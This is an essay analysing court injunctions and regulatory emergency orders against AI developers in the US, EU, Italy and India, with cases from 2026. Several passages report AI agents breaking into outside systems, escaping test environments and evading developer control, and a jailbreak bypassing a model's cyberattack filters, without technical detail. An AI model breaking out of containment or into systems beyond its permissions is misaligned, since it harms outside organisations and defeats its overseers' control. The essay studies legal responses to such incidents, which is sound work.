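Strictly requiring that harm be likely matters most when the feared harm is improbable but enormous. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage before trial, an expected harm of $100 million. Halting work on it would cost the developer $20 million, and the plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning. If the two probabilities are independent, the formula compares 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million with 0.7 × $20 million = $14 million and favors the injunction. Under *Winter*, the plaintiff fails the first two requirements, because a 30% chance of winning isn't likely success and a 1% chance of damage isn't likely harm. Even a plaintiff who was certain to win would fail the second. The size of the damage matters only to the later parts of the test, which the judge may never reach.

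In a similar case in 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the United States' role in the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that someone can sue over. Physicists had good reasons to consider the collider safe, so the result was right, but neither court had to assess those reasons.

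Nonprofit groups have brought a comparable claim about AI, alleging that companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic for humanity, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Any request for a preliminary injunction on that basis would face the same difficulty.

The strict test still has a sound defense, because the formula, like the expected-cost rule, can justify almost any order if the alleged disaster is large enough. No judge can tell from a few sworn statements whether the chance of that disaster is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Requiring "serious questions" on the merits is a reasonable compromise because it lets the size of the harm offset doubts about the law but still requires the plaintiff to have evidence that can stand up to questioning.

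A plaintiff can also choose a narrower claim. The groups in *Winter* argued that the Navy had failed to prepare an environmental impact statement, which they could prove without showing how many whales sonar would injure. In an AI case, the equivalent may be a claim that a developer broke its own published safety policy.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The parties spent the summer arguing over whether a state or federal court should hear the case. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI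 Knows It* (2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to the state court in Highlands County.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction. The most ambitious request would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Florida also wants the court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT, to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and to stop it from misrepresenting the product's safety. Other requests concern ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

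As evidence, the motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or tried to break into outside systems, including Hugging Face, the coding service RubyGems and US government websites. It also cites an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

The request about minors fits the case well. It follows from the June complaint and affects one group of users in one state. OpenAI could comply without changing the model, although it would have to find out which users are minors.

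The request about new models is much harder to grant. Florida filed its complaint before the Hugging Face attack in July, and a temporary injunction normally has to protect the rights at issue in the complaint. Florida could argue that the attacks are part of the public nuisance it alleged, or amend the complaint. It would also need to specify who would choose the independent guardrails and what they would have to achieve. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, writes that Florida wants the halt to last "until additional safety measures are in place". A company could not tell from this exit condition when it had complied.

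Altman had spoken publicly in favor of slowing down, so on the question of hardship, according to the motion, the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can support a slowdown that also binds its competitors and still lose a great deal from an order that binds it alone.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that on September 25, three days before the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which it ended on October 1. A voluntary pause makes an injunction look less urgent, but courts tend to give less weight to a pause that the defendant can end at any time.

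Several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. In October, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Boone's article was published seven weeks after Florida's motion and mentions no ruling on that motion.

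### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance, along with restitution and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. These are all remedies for the end of a case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has "injunction" in its title, but a plaintiff can ask for a permanent injunction without asking for a preliminary one. News accounts of the filing describe no motion for interim relief, and without one the suit imposes no restrictions before judgment.

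Bonta would have some advantages if he did. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government is enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant must then show that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm.

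Evidence would be the harder part. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of lacking the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework calls for. Bonta can try to prove this narrower type of claim from OpenAI's records without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Through the lawsuit, the state can also demand those records under a judge's supervision.

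An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are a good argument against an emergency order. It is a weaker argument that other labs have the same problem, since that suggests the public faces more risk.

### The refusal in Delhi

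The Delhi High Court acted on the opposite concern, that an injunction would harm the public. ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in November 2024 for training ChatGPT's models on its articles without permission. Before granting an interim injunction, Indian courts ask whether the plaintiff has a prima facie case, whether the balance of convenience favors an order, and whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable injury. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on July 24, 2026, about twenty months after ANI sued. A decision that slow does little to protect a plaintiff who needs urgent relief.

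Bansal found prima facie that the training fell within an exception in Indian copyright law and did not infringe ANI's rights, as Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* (2026). That finding alone was a strong reason to refuse an injunction, but the judge also wrote that one would be "detrimental to the growth of AI", especially to language models under development in India, and would hurt millions of Indian users, many of whom don't pay. The headline of Live Law's *'Irreparable Injury Would Be Caused To Public At Large'* (2026) comes from this second part of the reasoning.

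How much users would lose depends on the order. Withdrawing ChatGPT from India would affect all of them, while forbidding OpenAI to train future models on ANI's articles would affect hardly any. Bansal also considered other publishers, and wrote that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licenses from many sources, which is a prediction about an industry made before trial. A government-appointed committee had proposed a different policy, under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to but would have to pay royalties. The proposal weakens the claim that payment is unworkable, but it also supports the refusal, because a loss that royalties can compensate for is not irreparable.

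An appeal would go to a two-judge bench of the same court. The Indian Supreme Court held in *Wander v. Antox* (1990) that such a bench should not replace the first judge's view with its own unless that judge acted arbitrarily or ignored settled principles. An interim ruling can therefore shape how developers behave for years, even though the court may decide the copyright question differently after a trial.

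### Companies that seek injunctions against regulation

AI companies also seek injunctions against governments. xAI, which Musk founded, asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face, not just as applied to xAI. Its claim of irreparable harm is easy to understand, since no later judgment can make a published trade secret secret again. But a company has to identify its secrets, and the court refused the injunction in March 2026, partly because xAI had described them only in general terms.

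xAI has also failed to halt a Minnesota law on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The judge's reasoning dealt partly with delay. Judges treat delay as evidence about harm, because a company that can wait months before asking for an emergency order probably doesn't face an emergency. The federal appeals court that covers Minnesota held in *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023) that unreasonable delay can be enough to refuse an injunction. The plaintiff there was a student who had waited more than a year to challenge the end of a university gymnastics program.

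The same reasoning could also count against Florida, which waited almost four months to ask for urgent relief. Florida can answer that the dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of that time, and that many of the incidents it cites came to light after June.

Companies sometimes win injunctions. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction after the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges should generally not block a federal policy for everyone when an order covering the plaintiffs would give them complete relief. An injunction for one developer may therefore leave the challenged rule in force for its competitors.

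### Technical supervision and people outside the case

Courts have advantages as a source of interim measures. A company can contest the evidence before a preliminary injunction takes effect, the judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can correct the judge's errors. Outsiders can criticize Bansal's reasoning because it is public, whereas an agency that suspends a model on the basis of secret tests gives them much less to examine.

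Technical orders are hard for judges to supervise. If a Florida judge ordered independent guardrails, OpenAI and the state would soon disagree about whether a particular test was adequate, and the judge would have to settle it with little technical expertise and a full docket. Judges can appoint experts to help. The 2002 settlement of the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a three-person technical committee, which monitored the company's compliance for years. A judge issuing a preliminary injunction needs similar help within days, when the parties may not yet agree on what went wrong.

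Judges also hear mainly from the parties. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which began the Doe case, names several OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants but not the ex-boyfriend, who could lose access to ChatGPT without being a party to the case. His loss would be small compared with a credible threat of violence, and OpenAI had already cut off his access. An order against new models would affect far more people, including people outside Florida whom the models might help or harm.

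Outsiders can submit written arguments, known as amicus briefs, if the court permits. Law360's list of filings in Anthropic's case includes briefs from trade associations, former national security officials and Catholic moral theologians. Amicus briefs give the judge more points of view, but the process favors groups that can hire lawyers at short notice. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework is unlikely to file one, so the judge has to consider the teenager's loss without being prompted.

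## Emergency orders under European law

Some European authorities can restrict an AI product on their own initiative, whereas a judge has to wait for somebody to sue. Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the finished products that companies build from models. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on August 2, 2026, and by early December it had used only the mildest one, a request for information. Italy's data-protection authority had already restricted ChatGPT in March 2023.

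### From questions to a recall

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models, prefers to start informally. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the office plans to keep talking with developers and may use its formal powers if talks do not resolve its concerns. The first formal step is a request for documents and information under Article 91 of the Act.

If the answers are inadequate, the office can examine the model itself. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act and delayed parts of it, left this power unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may then evaluate a model to check that the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training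 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by issuing an alert that a majority of its members support. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The evaluation itself has no deadline.

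The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model, or to reduce a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. A developer that refuses any of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

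Before making a request, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the law. Binding commitments require a willing developer, but they are attractive when the facts are in dispute because the two sides can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

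### Interim orders before proceedings

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a quicker route. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

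The order has two conditions. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

Article 5(3) of the AI regulation specifies a trigger and a scope, but no duration, duty to gather evidence or exit condition. Its wording closely resembles that of the interim powers in EU competition law and in the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. However, both of those laws require an interim order to apply for a specified period, which the Commission may renew.

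The power is also available only before proceedings open. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, called this limit arbitrary because investigating a complex model may take a long time. Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on sale. The Commission neither removed the limit nor gave this confirmation, and the final provision has the same wording as the draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Read literally, the provision prevents the Commission from issuing a new interim order in a case once it opens formal proceedings, which is when its suspicions are likely to be strongest.

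It is also unclear what happens to a developer that ignores an interim order. The Act allows fines for breaking its rules, withholding information, denying access to a model and refusing a request under Article 93, but it does not list ignoring an interim order. The Commission could argue that disobedience breaches a developer's general duty to cooperate, but no court has ruled on this.

| Measure against a model | Evidence the text requires | Fine for refusing |
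|---|---|---|
| Meet basic duties (Article 93) | None beyond "necessary and appropriate" | Yes |
| Reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | None beyond "necessary and appropriate" | Yes |
| Interim order (Article 5(3)) | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Not stated |

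Developers have few rights under the regulation at this early stage. Once the Commission sends preliminary findings in a fine case, the developer has at least 21 days to answer them and can ask to see the file, but neither right applies to an interim order. *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, objected that Article 5(3) gives providers no chance to be heard.

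The AI Act addresses much of this objection. Article 94 extends to model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market-surveillance law, which covers product safety checks. Before acting, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also ask for an end date during that review.

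### A risky model that seems to comply

Suppose the developer in the hospital case sells its model in Europe. It has run the required tests, reported the results and followed its safety plan. The new bypass is alarming, and an interim order would be most useful during the first week, but the Commission cannot issue one then because nobody can point to a rule that the developer has broken. It cannot request mitigation either, because it has not yet carried out an evaluation that could raise a "serious and substantiated concern".

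The gap is smaller for the most capable models. Article 55 of the Act requires their developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so leaving a known serious flaw unrepaired may itself infringe the Act. But the developer in the example calls the flaw minor and is working on a repair. The Commission would have to take a side in the dispute to find a prima facie infringement, and the interim order is supposed to leave that dispute unresolved.

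The Commission's other option is to request a restriction under Article 93, which does not depend on an evaluation or an infringement. Oddly, the Commission formally needs more evidence to ask a developer for a better safeguard than to ask it to recall the whole model, though a court would probably expect solid evidence for a recall. A request to keep anonymous accounts from using the model is easier to defend, and it is probably the best tool the Commission has in such a case.

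Legislators dealt with the same problem more directly in the AI Act. Under Article 82, a national authority that has evaluated a high-risk system can require the company to remove a risk even if the system complies with the Act. High-risk systems include some that employers use to screen job applicants. However, the omnibus postponed the main rules on such systems to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

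### A disputed legal basis

An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law that the European Parliament and the Council have passed. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a regulation may not amend or supplement the parent law. So the Commission can order interim measures against models only if the AI Act already gives it that power in some form.

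The regulation cites two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to keep a model off the market isn't an evaluation, and the Commission issues it before any such proceedings begin. The regulation's stated scope covers only these two subjects. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give reasons for the rules, mention requests for measures but not interim orders.

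CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3), arguing that the AI Act and the market-surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems. CCIA Europe is right that neither law expressly provides for an interim order against a model, but it understates the Commission's existing powers. Article 93 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to request a model's withdrawal or recall.

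Uuk, by contrast, strongly supported the provision. Failures in a model can spread quickly to the products that depend on it, and Uuk considers fast action consistent with the precautionary principle, which is part of EU law. That is a good reason to want the power, but it doesn't show that Parliament and the Council granted it.

The Commission's best defense is probably a competition case, *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them, because its power to end infringements would be ineffective if the damage was done before the final decision. The Commission could likewise argue that its power to request a recall implies a power to take interim measures.

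One difficulty with the analogy is that the measures in *Camera Care* had to be temporary and the company had to have a hearing. Another is that legislators have since written interim powers into the competition rules and the two main laws on digital platforms, so the lack of such powers in the AI Act looks like a choice. On balance the critics have the stronger case, and a request under Article 93 would be legally safer for the Commission.

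A developer that receives an interim order can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, and can argue there that the regulation behind it is invalid. The order stays in force while the case is pending unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show a prima facie case and urgency, and the court weighs the interests on both sides, much as an American judge does with a preliminary injunction.

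### Proportionality

Every measure described here must also be proportionate. The Court of Justice set out the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in farm animals. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, it must be the least onerous of the suitable measures available, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim.

In the hospital example, restricting anonymous accounts is less onerous than suspending the model, but it also protects less, so the Commission could argue that it is not a real alternative. The outcome then depends on the last part of the test. On the earlier figures, a suspension prevents enough extra harm to outweigh its extra cost only if the probability of a serious flaw is above 30%. Judges do not make this calculation, and they usually give authorities considerable latitude on technical questions.

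Under EU law, uncertainty alone does not make a measure disproportionate. In March 1996, the Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists reported a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. Britain challenged the ban, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 1998, holding that the EU's institutions may protect people's health before it is fully clear whether a risk is real and how serious it is. The Commission had presented the ban as an emergency measure pending a fuller review, but it lasted more than three years.

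Authorities must also meet a minimum standard of evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific disagreement. But it held that an authority may not rely on a purely hypothetical risk, and must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow. In an AI case, a bypass that a second laboratory has reproduced would be much better evidence than a general argument that future models could be dangerous.

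An order against a model can affect far more people than an order against a single product. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could disrupt many applications built on the same model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. The Commission should count the disruption as a drawback of the order. The open-source problem concerns whether the order is suitable at all, since an order to stop distributing a model does little once copies are in circulation.

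### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had already volunteered documents, but the office judged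 these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

As of December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson said in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Opening proceedings would not restrict either company's models.

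The main legal obstacle is the EU AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

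The official's position makes practical sense, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale. But as written, the exemption depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe. It can also point out that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its use. Until a court decides the question, a prima facie finding of infringement in a case like this would be open to challenge, and so would any interim order that relied on it.

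Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### National measures against AI systems

Article 79 of the Act gives national authorities a separate procedure for AI systems. When an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within fifteen working days at most.

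If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures on its own national market. It can prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states and explains the breach, the risk, the intended duration of the measure and the company's arguments.

The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and the other states must take appropriate measures on their own markets. If one objects, the Commission consults the company and the state that took the measure, and decides within six months of the notification. It can require every member state to act or tell that state to lift its measure.

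The periods are shorter for practices that the Act bans outright, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. The omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. If the Dutch authority restricted such an app and no other state objected, the restriction could extend to the whole Union within weeks.

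Unusually for provisional measures, these require the authority to have completed an evaluation and found a breach, not just made a prima facie finding. They are also confirmed if no other state objects, whereas a measure with a sunset clause would lapse unless it was renewed. The procedure works well for extending a sound national decision across Europe, but it isn't a fast way to respond to a new danger that nobody has evaluated.

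It may also not apply to the best-known products. As Christoph explains, the version of the omnibus that legislators were negotiating in May 2026 gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model.

### Italy's orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has allowed national authorities to temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on March 30, 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

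The order took effect at once and gave OpenAI twenty days to report what it was doing about these problems. It forbade OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy and had no fixed end date. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. On April 11, the Garante published its terms for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by April 30. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to that use, provide a way to correct or erase false information, and ask users to confirm their age. It could introduce a fuller age-verification system later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after about four weeks.

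The condition for lifting the order was workable because OpenAI could tell what it had to do and could do it within weeks. Nobody had to settle how dangerous language models were, because the Garante relied on duties that applied to any company handling personal data. A plaintiff in court may likewise do better with a narrow claim than with a prediction of catastrophe.

The order still disrupted work. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output on the coding platform GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Interest in tools to bypass the block also rose. Output may therefore have recovered partly because people evaded the order, in which case the order became both less disruptive and less effective over time.

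The Garante finished its investigation long after the restriction ended. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for GDPR breaches. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The ruling concerned the fine and came almost three years after ChatGPT's return, so it could not undo the four-week interruption for Italian users or OpenAI.

The order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came even faster. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer "completely insufficient" and, on January 30, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated. It acted largely because the companies had refused to provide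 information, which is easier to establish than harm. But the order set no end date, and a company that denies the authority's jurisdiction is unlikely to negotiate the terms on which it could resume service.

Italy would now find it harder to act alone against OpenAI. In 2023 the company had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could proceed independently. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data in February 2024, and the Irish authority now leads on the company's compliance with the GDPR. Other authorities can still adopt urgent measures on their own territory, but for no more than three months.

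## The United States' eighteen-day suspension of two Anthropic models

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act. When officials wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, they used export controls, which restrict what goods and technologies companies may send or reveal to foreigners. On June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. The department lifted the last of the controls on June 30.

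### A report from Amazon

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. The filters therefore kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release.

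Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a White House call about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

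Accounts of the next day conflict. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, without being given details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

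### How a license requirement became an emergency stop

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, often before issuing broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

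Anthropic had no license on the evening of June 12, so the license requirement immediately made every transfer the letter covered illegal. The requirement was formally milder than a ban because the company could apply for permission, but the transfers would stay illegal until Commerce approved an application or lifted the requirement. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

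According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal bases were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. An export control expert told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026) that Commerce had never used the interim controls power before.

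On paper, the letter restricted only foreigners, and American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models. But under the "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers.

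In practice, the order cut off all users, because it was already in force and Anthropic could not reliably check their nationality in real time. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses whose software relied on the models could lose service even if their staff were all American. The order affected more people than it legally covered partly because it took effect so quickly. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some business customers whose employees' citizenship was already on record.

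The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce waited two weeks before exempting these employees, and it exempted them only for Mythos.

### Doubts about the legal authority

Someone who uses a model over the internet sends and receives text, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

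Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule applies to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners from any country. The government could answer that access does give away the technology, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the essay notes that the department has not treated "potential access" to a technology as a release of it. On balance, the critics have the better legal argument.

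No court settled the question while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, but the order ended a week later. The suit would also have been hard to win quickly, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

### How serious the bypass was

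David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the bypass gave users access to a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

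Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the results as a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. But every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

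The public evidence mostly favors Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied much of it and the government published none. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, although many of them had probably not seen the report.

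If Anthropic's tests are right, the order prevented very little harm. Suppose attackers in the hospital case could get 95% of the same help from other models. The $60 million suspension would then prevent $25 million of harm instead of $500 million, so it would not be worth its cost even if the flaw were certain to be serious.

The government's best reply is that the reported bypass mattered mainly as a sign that the filters were weak. If Amazon's researchers could get past them in one way within days, someone else might find a way to unlock all of Mythos's capabilities, which other models could not match. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found such a "universal" bypass, but that someone probably would eventually. The dispute therefore depends on how much a minor bypass raises the probability of a major one. Testing the reported technique on weaker models cannot show this. Paying skilled attackers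 to spend a week trying to break Fable's filters would have produced more useful evidence.

Anthropic's frequent warnings about Mythos had also given officials reason to worry. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you "describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you.

Officials may have had other reasons. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and trust had suffered after Anthropic expanded the list of organizations with access to an earlier version of Mythos. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. If Chinese access was the real concern, Anthropic could not have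 ended the order by proving that the bypass was harmless.

### Three ways out

The license requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials described several conditions for lifting it. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic fixed the bypass. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding filters nobody could bypass.

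Anthropic could meet the first condition but had no control over the second. It probably could not meet the third, because many security experts think every current model is vulnerable to some bypass. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask, among other things, what criteria he would use to lift the requirement (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

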